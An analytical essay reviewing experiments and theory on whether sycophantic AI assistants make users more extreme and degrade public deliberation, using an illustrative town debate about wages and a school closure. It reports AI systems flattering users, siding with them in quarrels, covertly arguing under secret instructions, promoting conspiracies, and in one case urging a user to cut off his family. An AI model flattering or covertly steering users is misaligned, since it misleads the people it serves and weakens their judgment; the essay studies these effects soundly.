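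Researchers measure this kind of change in several ways that are easy to mix up. *Attitude extremity* is the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale, so Joan's is 2 and Pete's is 1. *Certainty* is how sure people are of their position. Pete could become more certain while staying at 3. *Polarization* describes a whole population and, in its plainest sense, means that opposing groups hold positions far apart. *Affective polarization* is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

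Any of these can change without the others. If Joan moves to 7 and Pete to 2, both become more extreme and the gap between them grows from 3 points to 5. If both instead move up a point, Joan becomes more extreme and Pete less so, but the gap is still 3. They could also come to agree about wages but still dislike each other because of how they vote.

The fear that flattering AI polarizes people depends on four steps:

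1. People reveal their political leanings to an assistant.
2. The assistant gives each of them more support than the merits justify.
3. They take this support at face value and move further in the direction they already leaned.
4. Since they started on opposite sides, the sides move apart.

The users in the colored-ball example split in roughly this way, but they never see a ball from the real bag. The third step is the doubtful one because an actual assistant has a lot of information about minimum wages, and even a flattering reply to Pete may include some facts he would rather not hear.

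### Chatbots instructed to agree

The best support for the fear that flattering AI drives citizens' opinions apart comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' views in one group and to question them in another. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

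The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers left out the unmodified chatbot and made two versions each of the validating and questioning chatbots, one that gave facts and one that only agreed or disagreed.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the questioning ones did the reverse. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer. People also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, which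 suggests that Joan would notice a slant against her more readily than one in her favor.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, Rathje and colleagues found that unmodified chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, and even the chatbots with explicit instructions shifted them only "sometimes". Reports of the study tend to leave out the result for unmodified chatbots. If the groups in the first two experiments were equal in size, around 525 people used an unmodified chatbot, which is enough to make a large effect unlikely but not to rule out a small one. The experiments therefore show that a company could build a chatbot that makes people more extreme in a single conversation, but not that the chatbots people were using in 2025 did so. The study came out as a preprint in September 2025, and no journal version appears to have followed.

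Even the result for validating chatbots conflicts with another study. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues including housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that they strengthened anyone's attitudes. The results may differ partly because arguing for somebody's view isn't quite the same as praising them for holding it, but neither result is settled.

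### Opposed groups that moved closer

Conlon and Schwardmann, in the October 2026 version of their paper, compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty that other economists had assembled for a different purpose. In one, participants could send any part of $3 to a stranger. The experimenters would double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Other tasks involved dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund, redistributing a contest winner's prize, and judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

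Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending little or a substantial amount. In some tasks they then decided straight away, while in others they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. These chats started from a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

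The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favored the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet it brought participants with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both sides moving by similar amounts. The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginal evidence of divergence was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

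Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% of them predicted that the chatbot would drive choices apart. Being asked about sycophancy just beforehand may have nudged them toward that answer.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the convergence a little. Three of the tasks allowed only two choices, so anything that made participants waver could move them only toward the other side. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' certainty about the better option, as they had done in the question to the experts, the convergence fell to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

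The more sycophantic version shows that flattery has some effect. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that suited the user, and 77% of its arguments were supportive. Almost all of the convergence disappeared, but the sides didn't end up further apart than with no chatbot. Across tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the effect better than the chatbot's agreement did, and much better than its compliments. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests the same, as does the number puzzle, in which enthusiastic praise did no visible harm of its own.

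People who had used the ordinary chatbot also felt more confident that they had decided well. Some of this confidence was deserved, because their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. They also became more confident in tasks that depended on taste or values, where we can't check whether the added confidence was deserved. Certainty can therefore rise while polarization falls. Joan and Pete might finish their conversations closer together on the minimum wage, but each a little surer of being right.

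#### Do users want more flattery?

This result would be less reassuring if competition were about to make chatbots more sycophantic, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The companies' newer models were no more sycophantic than those from 2024.

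Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance.

That seems to contradict the finding by Rathje and colleagues that people consistently preferred validating chatbots, and a similar one by Cheng and colleagues. But participants in those studies compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared a more flattering chatbot with one that already flattered them a good deal. People may like agreement only up to a point, and developers may have found roughly where that point is. If so, companies have little reason to either add or remove flattery.

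### Correcting for a known slant

In Conlon and Schwardmann's simple model of discounting, slanted advice can bring people together because users expect flattery and correct for it. Suppose Joan thinks a higher minimum wage would create 10,000 jobs in the state, and Pete thinks it would destroy 10,000. The assistant's best estimate is a gain of 2,000, but it shifts the number by 4,000 toward the view of whoever is asking, so it tells Joan a gain of 6,000 and Pete a loss of 2,000. If both know the size of the shift, they can undo it and recover the same honest estimate of 2,000.

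Each then takes a weighted average of the old belief and the corrected advice. Write *w* for the weight on the advice, *β* for the actual slant, *β̄* for the slant that users expect, and *G* for the gap between them at the start. Then

change in the gap = *w* × [2(*β* − *β̄*) − *G*]

When users expect as much flattery as they get (*β* = *β̄*), the gap shrinks by *w* × *G*, however heavy the flattery is. The weight *w* depends on how reliable the advice is, so it falls if the assistant's information is poor or its slant varies unpredictably. The table uses a weight of one half, and all of its numbers are invented.

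| Slant, and what users make of it | Joan hears | Pete hears | Joan's new estimate | Pete's new estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 10,000 | −10,000 | 20,000 |
| 4,000, and both correct for it | 6,000 | −2,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 | 10,000 |
| 4,000, and both believe it | 6,000 | −2,000 | 8,000 | −6,000 | 14,000 |
| 12,000, and both correct for only 4,000 | 14,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 | 18,000 |
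| 12,000, and both believe it | 14,000 | −10,000 | 12,000 | −10,000 | 22,000 |

The fourth row resembles the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. Users corrected for the amount of flattery they were used to but received more, and their opinions hardly converged.

The third row is a problem for the explanation, however. Joan and Pete believe everything the assistant tells them there, and they still end up closer together, because its two answers are closer together than their original beliefs were. Slanted advice divides people only if it is more extreme than what they already think. The convergence in the experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone discounted the advice, since users who trusted it completely could also have converged if the slant was moderate.

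Better evidence for discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (*p* = 0.02), which fits the idea that they had learned what to expect. But frequent users also found the chatbot more useful, so they may just have given its advice more weight. The trial of warning labels described earlier counts somewhat against discounting. Months of experience may teach users something that a label can't, but nobody has shown this.

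In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, knowing about the flattery only partly protected users. Joan only has to subtract a number whose average size she knows, but Chandra's user has to work out how often this particular chatbot is choosing its facts to please her. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is also about the average gap between two groups, while Chandra's is about how often somebody becomes nearly certain of a falsehood. Both results can hold at once, since in a town of 10,000 people the average disagreement could shrink while thirty residents became convinced of something absurd.

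The experiment is limited as evidence about politics mainly because so little in it touched on identity. The policy task named no party, each decision took a few minutes, and nobody's friends will think less of them for sending a stranger $1 instead of $2. Pete's view of the minimum wage, by contrast, may be tied to his small business, his church and everyone he has lunch with, and he may hold on to it for reasons that no chatbot's arguments address. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but they say flattery could have stronger effects on questions more closely tied to identity. The results of Rathje and colleagues on abortion and gun control are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

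### A pull toward expert opinion

Some writers expect chatbots to bring people's opinions closer together. In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams's central claim is that social media shifted power from experts and gatekeepers toward the public, whereas language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back toward experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

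Williams thinks social media helped populists by "exposing voters to widespread non-elite perspectives" and making it easier to organize around them, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. In his view, these perspectives were already common, but newspapers and broadcasters had kept them out. He thinks chatbots reverse this because millions of people with different politics put their questions to a few systems whose answers lean toward evidence and expertise. Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who called language models an "epistemically converging" technology. Hvylya reports that Williams regards his own thesis as highly speculative.

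If Joan and Pete get much the same answer about wages, and both believe it, their opinions will move closer together. Sycophancy could weaken this effect, because a sycophantic answer depends on who is asking. But the answers would have to differ a great deal before they stopped bringing opinions closer. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave each side a friendlier version of the facts, and the versions still overlapped enough to draw people together.

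John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested a similar idea empirically later that month. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and concluded that social media is populist and polarizing while AI is elitist and technocratizing. The researchers who run the survey don't assign respondents to use or avoid chatbots, so this evidence can't show whether chatbots change people's minds. Researchers can compare chatbots' answers with the public's opinions, but that only shows where the answers fall relative to those opinions. They can also compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, but the two groups probably differed to begin with.

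The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) objects to the assumption that chatbots inherently carry the wisdom of crowds and social media the madness of crowds. The evidence supports the objection. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants trusted the one promoting the conspiracy more.

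The same experiments also offer some support for Williams. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote one. Later corrections could undo the damage. Developers can therefore build a pull toward the experts into a chatbot, but they could also remove it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

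#### When the experts are wrong

Even reliably moving people toward expert opinion would have drawbacks. Experts make mistakes, and two people who rely on the same source will share its mistakes. Suppose the higher minimum wage would actually destroy 8,000 jobs. Pete's original guess of 10,000 was off by 2,000. After correcting perfectly for the assistant's flattery, he believes it would destroy 4,000, so he is now off by 4,000. Joan's estimate has improved by more than his has worsened, so the average error has fallen. But Pete, the only person in the street who understood the problem, is now less likely to speak up about it.

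This could make opinion across a whole country more uniform without making it more accurate. If everyone got the same bad estimate from a few models, fewer people would have independent grounds to doubt it. This worry applies even to perfectly candid assistants, so it isn't about flattery, but it means that convergence shouldn't count as a benefit in itself.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts. He recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 with complete confidence and treated his credentials as an answer to his critics. A patient with a good AI assistant could have asked what the trials showed. Page and Williams disagree less than their titles suggest if "expert opinion" means the balance of the published evidence. A tool that makes this evidence easy to consult could move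 the public toward the consensus and also help people challenge a professor who departs from it on television.

A different objection is that an assistant may be moderate about policy and still flatter users about everything else. It might give Pete a balanced account of minimum wages and later assure him that he was right to shout at Joan about her yard sign. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users in quarrels where most outsiders blamed the user. Measuring the models' politics wouldn't have revealed this. If Pete ends up with a milder view of minimum wages but a lower opinion of Joan, the survey will still record him as less polarized.

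### Disliking the other side

People's feelings about their political opponents can change without any change in their opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Each participant picked a political issue, described their position on it, and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The experiment varied party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with human partners because people from the other party usually disagree.

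The main measure was the difference between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, which Kim and colleagues regard as the normal condition of political talk. Compared with that group:

| Chatbot's party and opinion | Difference in warmth between the parties | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
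|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 points lower (11%) | 9.6 points lower (19%) |
| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 points lower (7%) | 4.6 points lower (9%) |

Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them made people warmer toward that party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them had less effect, mostly by making them cooler toward their own party. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed also seemed to help, but this result disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Participants' own positions on the issue didn't change in any group. They found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later.

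The most successful chatbot in the experiment agreed with the user, which complicates the story about flattery. Its agreement worked because it came from an unexpected source. A Republican who hears "you have a point" from someone he takes for a Democrat learns something about Democrats that he wouldn't learn from a fellow Republican. Ordinary assistants don't usually announce a party, so their agreement might have neither effect, or its effect might depend on which side users suspect the assistant is on. And because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, we can't tell whether agreement from a chatbot on their own side made people more hostile or left them as they were.

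Disagreement from a chatbot can also help without a party label. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting, most of them with a chatbot that took the opposite side. People who defended their own view against the chatbot's objections became less polarized than people told to play devil's advocate, in both their opinions and their feelings about opponents. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is at least some evidence that a flattering assistant deprives people of something useful by keeping the other side's arguments from them.

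But less hostility doesn't guarantee more support for democratic norms. In the same experiment, people who defended their own view against the chatbot supported those norms less than people who wrote an essay on their own. Only 58 people wrote essays in total, so the finding is fragile, but it is still a good reason to measure hostility and support for democratic norms separately.

### How often does politics come up?

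In all of these experiments, researchers made people talk about the subject. Outside a study, a flattering assistant can affect someone's politics only if they bring politics up, and they will mostly be asking about things like recipes and spreadsheets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the largest test of influence in everyday use. It concerns counter-argument rather than flattery, but it provides substantial evidence of how much political influence of any kind reaches users.

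The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

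Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the effect on the full three-question scale narrowly passed the researchers' test.

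A large part of the problem was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it connects to everyday subjects like jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had heard it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end the share had reached 60%. Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068. A median of 54 words in passing seems to persuade people less than a real discussion would.

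Flattery would face some of the same limits. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. At 5.75%, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a political one about every twelve days. A small number of politically engaged people probably have most of the political conversations, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

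In other respects, flattery is easier than covert persuasion. An assistant that argues against Pete has to find an opportunity to do so, while one that flatters him can wait until he gives his opinion and then agree. Users whose assistant had covertly argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, even though the argument was mild. Rathje and colleagues found that people don't see a validating chatbot as biased. A company that tries to change its users' politics might therefore lose users, while one that hardens their existing views might not.

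We also can't assume that the figure of 0.034 applies to flattery. People who hear their own view repeated may have nothing new to consider, unlike people who hear a good argument against their view, but they are also less likely to resist what they hear. An eight-week trial of political flattery in normal use could produce a higher or lower figure, and nobody has published one.

### A trial that could settle the question

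A decisive study would combine the long, realistic use in Velez and colleagues' trial with the comparison groups used in the shorter experiments. It would run for months, preferably through an election, and let users choose their own topics. It would randomly assign people from both sides of several partisan issues to an ordinary assistant, a more flattering one, a candid one, or no new assistant. The last group would be the hardest to arrange, because most participants would already have another assistant on their phones. It would still be worth including, because the experiments on quarrels were hard to interpret when they lacked such a group.

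The researchers would have to measure position, certainty and feelings toward opponents separately, since they can move in different directions. They should also test whether participants still change their minds when they see good evidence against their views, because an increase in certainty matters much less if such evidence quickly reverses it. They should record how often each person discussed politics and what the assistant replied, so that they could tell whether a null result arose because participants resisted the flattery or because they rarely discussed politics.

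Such a study would need a larger sample than that of Velez and colleagues, who measured their effect with a standard error of 0.018 using 2,566 people who finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 in a similar comparison, researchers would need 5,000 to 6,000 people to finish, and more for each additional version of the assistant. Even then, if flattery strongly affects only a small minority, as the simulations suggest it might, an average over the whole sample could miss them. Researchers would have to decide in advance how to identify people whose opinions had moved a long way, and keep following them after the other participants had finished.

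## What flattery does to public deliberation

Flattering assistants could spoil the conversations in which people try to settle something together, even without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose Joan and Pete's town has to decide whether to close the smaller of its two elementary schools. Pete wants to close it because he thinks that would save $300,000 a year, and Joan wants to keep it. The evening before the town meets to discuss the closure and then vote, each of them talks it over with an AI assistant, and each assistant agrees with its user.

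*Deliberation* means settling a common question by exchanging reasons with people who may disagree. At a meeting about whether to close a school to save $300,000, for example, people need to hear objections. If nobody mentions that closing the school would mean running three more buses, the savings figure goes unchallenged. They also need some facts in common, such as how many children attend the school. They have to be ready to change their minds, or the discussion can't affect the vote. And they have to give reasons that could matter to people on the other side.

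The American philosopher John Rawls built an ideal of *public reason* around reasons of this kind. Citizens of a democracy use the power of the state over one another, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that they should justify its use with reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. "My church forbids it" gives people outside the church no reason to ban something, whereas "it poisons the river" is a reason for everyone, even those who end up voting the other way. Rawls meant the ideal mainly for constitutional questions and basic justice, so he would not have required it in an argument about a school, but the habit is useful there too.

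In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, compares three models of democratic decision-making and prefers one she takes from John Dewey. On this view, democracy pools information from people in different situations and uses feedback, such as protests and regular elections, to correct its mistakes. The bus driver, for example, knows something about the school that the town treasurer doesn't. If the town closes the school and the savings never appear, angry parents and the next election give it a chance to reverse the decision.

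By Rawls's standard, Pete's assistant goes wrong by approving his reasons without checking whether Joan could accept them. On Anderson's account, it might also do harm later by helping him explain away the missing savings.

Philosophers disagree about how much public deliberation a democracy needs. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought citizens only had to choose their leaders, which stubborn, flattered voters can still do. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, argues from more demanding theories, in which citizens also take part in public debate. He doesn't discuss sycophancy, but he describes a similar danger, that people who hear only views like their own can end up with "too much certainty" and lose some of their *epistemic agency*, or control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Once they no longer listen or revise, he writes, "All one can do then is (let people)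 vote." Flattery could therefore ruin a deliberative democracy while barely affecting the kind Schumpeter described.

Coeckelbergh also warns of insults, threats and violence between groups that no longer share any facts. This warning rests on argument rather than data, and it assumes that AI splits the public into separate bubbles. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence between people with opposite leanings, which gives reason to doubt that ordinary assistants currently do this.

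### Preparing for the meeting with a flatterer

A flattering conversation with an AI the night before could damage the meeting. Pete may arrive surer than his evidence warrants, believe that his view has already survived criticism, or bring well-made arguments for his own side and nothing else.

How much flattering AI affects public deliberation depends on how people argue without it. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in exchanges with others. People usually think of reasoning as a way to improve their own knowledge, but it often does this badly because they look for arguments that support what they already think, which lets false beliefs survive. They are better at finding flaws in other people's arguments than in their own. A group can therefore divide the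 work, with each person making the best case for their own side and leaving the criticism to their opponents.

This division of labor fails without opponents. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) applies the theory to AI and treats sycophancy as one-sided reasoning on the user's behalf that nobody challenges. Pete comes up with reasons to close the school, and the assistant, which could have criticized them, comes up with more.

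The theory gives surprisingly little reason to worry about polished one-sided arguments, however. If Pete's assistant turns his hunch about money into a clear case, and Joan's does the same for her worry about six-year-olds spending an hour on a bus, people at the meeting hear two good cases instead of two muddled ones. Lawyers prepare like this, and few people think trials would go better if they didn't. It becomes a problem if only one side has this help, or if Pete can't answer questions about a case he didn't build himself. Current assistants also seldom leave the other side out completely. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, nearly four in ten of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning.

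Unearned confidence is worse if it stops people from listening, but it may not. A woman can be sure that the school should stay open and still want to hear from the treasurer. The evidence that ordinary flattery makes people surer is also mixed. In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, users of a flattering chatbot were no more certain than users of a neutral one.

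The belief that one's view has already passed a test is probably the most dangerous, because it gives Pete a respectable reason not to test it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to see validating chatbots as unbiased, which *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes as a "bias blind spot" that is especially insidious for deliberation. In the research behind the three-week trial, people who discussed a personal problem with the flattering chatbot also felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough. If the same happens with public questions, Pete might feel that he has deliberated enough and stay home. But these findings come from individuals' survey answers, and nobody checked whether those people then avoided a discussion or listened less in one.

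### A bubble or an echo chamber?

Critics often say that flattering AI puts each user in an echo chamber. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen says he thinks people use that phrase for two different things. He defines an *epistemic bubble* as a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. He imagines someone whose Facebook friends are all professors of aesthetics, so she hears about every new development in the New York art scene but misses her country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members have learned to distrust outsiders. His main example is the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave his listeners reasons to disbelieve other news sources before they had heard what those sources reported.

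Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. A person inside a bubble may only need to hear the missing argument. Inside an echo chamber, the same argument can backfire, because members already regard the people making it as liars.

A flattering assistant is usually more like a bubble. It leaves out the three buses but doesn't tell Pete to distrust the bus driver. If that is all it does, the damage may end when Pete hears the driver speak at the meeting. This is the best reason for hope about flattery's effect on deliberation, but it only applies if Pete attends.

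Nguyen also explains how a bubble inflates confidence. Someone who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a circle of trusted people *because* they believe in it too, and then takes their agreement as confirmation. Since he chose them for agreeing with him, he should give their agreement much less weight. Nguyen calls this error "bootstrapped corroboration". The error is harder to notice with an assistant. Pete didn't choose it for its opinions about schools, and it may have no settled opinion about them. It adjusts to him during the conversation, so its agreement looks to him like an independent second opinion.

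When the assistant comments on people who disagree with the user, it starts to create something closer to an echo chamber. If Pete complains that the parents' group is hysterical and the assistant sympathizes, he goes to the meeting with a reason to dismiss the parents before they have said anything. Eugene Torres, the accountant whose chatbot advised him to cut ties with his family, was an extreme case. The effect is stronger when people mistake agreement for objectivity, because they then trust the flatterer more than an honest critic.

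Still, Nguyen's echo chamber is a community held together by shared beliefs about whom to trust, and a man alone with his phone isn't a community. Nguyen also mentions a "personal" kind, which well-meaning people can build for themselves on subjects where no test shows who the experts are. He thinks morality may be such a subject, so the personal kind may fit Joan better than Pete. The town will find out within a year whether Pete was right about the money, but if Joan's assistant tells her that small schools are worth more than lower taxes, no set of accounts will ever show her whether it judged well.

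### A vote of 101 people

A simple calculation shows how much a town could lose if discussion worked less well. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose that 101 people vote on whether closing the school would save money, that they vote independently, and that each has the same probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

probability that the majority is right = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

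Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 101 voters are right.

| | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 48% | 34% |
| After discussion | 55% | 84% |
| After discussion, if validation halves what it adds | 51.5% | 62% |

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle behind this in 1785. When voters are each a little more likely to be right than wrong, their mistakes tend to cancel out and the majority does much better than any one of them. The majority does worse than any one of them when they are each a little more likely to be wrong. In the example, discussion changes which of these cases applies to the town.

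Of every hundred voters, 52 start out wrong, and discussion reduces that number to 45, perhaps because seven of them hadn't thought of the buses before. If half of those seven don't change their minds because an assistant has assured them that the savings are solid, the average gain in accuracy per voter falls from 7 percentage points to 3.5, and the town's chance of a correct decision falls by 22 percentage points.

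If flattery only made people more certain of votes they were going to cast anyway, the majority would be right exactly as often as before, because a voter who goes from 60% sure to 95% sure casts the same vote. The damage has to come from flattery's effect on the discussion before the vote, either because people who would have changed their minds don't, or because a driver who knows about the buses is so sure everybody else does too that she doesn't come to it.

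The assumption that people vote independently is optimistic. Suppose the town splits into eleven blocs of nine or ten people, and everyone in a bloc votes the same way because they rely on the same source. With *p* still at 55%, the majority is right only about 63% of the time, so copying lowers its accuracy nearly as much as losing half the benefit of discussion. Flattery isn't obviously to blame for this, since an assistant that told Joan and Pete different things would make their votes less correlated than a candid one would.

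Condorcet's result is one of the two models that Anderson finds inferior to Dewey's, partly because it doesn't represent what happens after the vote. A town that wrongly closes a school can look at the accounts a year later and reopen it, at some cost. A 62% chance of being right is tolerable if people notice their mistakes, so flattery that keeps them from noticing could do more harm in the years after the vote than it did in the vote itself.

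### Talking to a chatbot before talking to people

No published experiment seems to have had people talk to a flattering assistant and then deliberate as a group, though two studies from 2026 come fairly close.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a flattering chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an old model. The chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave arguments on both sides. Participants then discussed the question online for about ten minutes, one-on-one rather than in a group, with someone they believed was another participant. This person was a research assistant following a script, who disagreed with them at first and gradually moved toward a consensus.

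After talking to the agreeing chatbot, people expressed agreement with the other person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if flattery made people obstinate. Song and colleagues suggest that participants picked up the chatbot's manner.

Only the difference between the agreeing and opposing chatbots was statistically significant, and even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test treated 502 exchanges as independent although each person had contributed about six of them. The setup also made agreement easy, since the discussion didn't end until both sides had reached a consensus, and people can say "good point" to a stranger without changing their minds. Song and colleagues measured changes of opinion straight after the chatbot conversation, not after the human one. They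 found that 59% of those who had faced the opposing chatbot had changed their stance, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one, so flattery did no worse than balance on that measure.

The larger study used real groups but no flattering chatbot. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss facial recognition by the police, work requirements for Medicaid or federal money for public broadcasting. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to a strictly neutral chatbot that helped them separate what they knew from what they were assuming and imagine how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

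Groups that had prepared with the chatbot had better discussions than groups in the video condition. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of how well members gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground, and about 62% of them scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. That shift is roughly what Mercier and Sperber would expect of people reasoning with nobody to answer them, though it was small and only just significant (*p* = 0.041).

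The same language model ran the preparatory chats and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of language it had encouraged people to use. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, which lessens this concern but doesn't remove it.

Their result supports one step in the argument about flattery, that a few minutes with a chatbot can affect a later discussion among people. It doesn't show which way a flattering chatbot would push that discussion. Adding a fourth group with a flattering chatbot to the same design would be fairly inexpensive. Simulating the whole experiment would cost even less, but the results would be untrustworthy. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI agents started from the answers real participants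 had given before a discussion. Discussion improved the answers of 41% of the human groups. The simulated groups improved more often and agreed far too readily, so they would be poor substitutes for a town meeting where people hold firmly to their views.

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on why people might prefer flattery to useful argument. Their participants talked with chatbots that spoke as members of a political party. They wrote their most responsive and detailed messages when a chatbot from the other party disagreed with them. But they enjoyed these conversations less, and were less willing to talk politics again with the party the chatbot represented, than people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them. Deliberation is mostly voluntary, so good arguments are of limited use to the public if few people want to take part.

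### When the assistant joins the discussion

The assistant can also help people take part in public debate. Pete can ask for the best case against closing the school and get a decent one in ten seconds. A neighbor who left school at fifteen, or who speaks English as a third language, can send the council a clear letter for the first time in his life. A fair assessment has to weigh these gains against the losses from flattery, and some of the gains have better experimental support than the losses.

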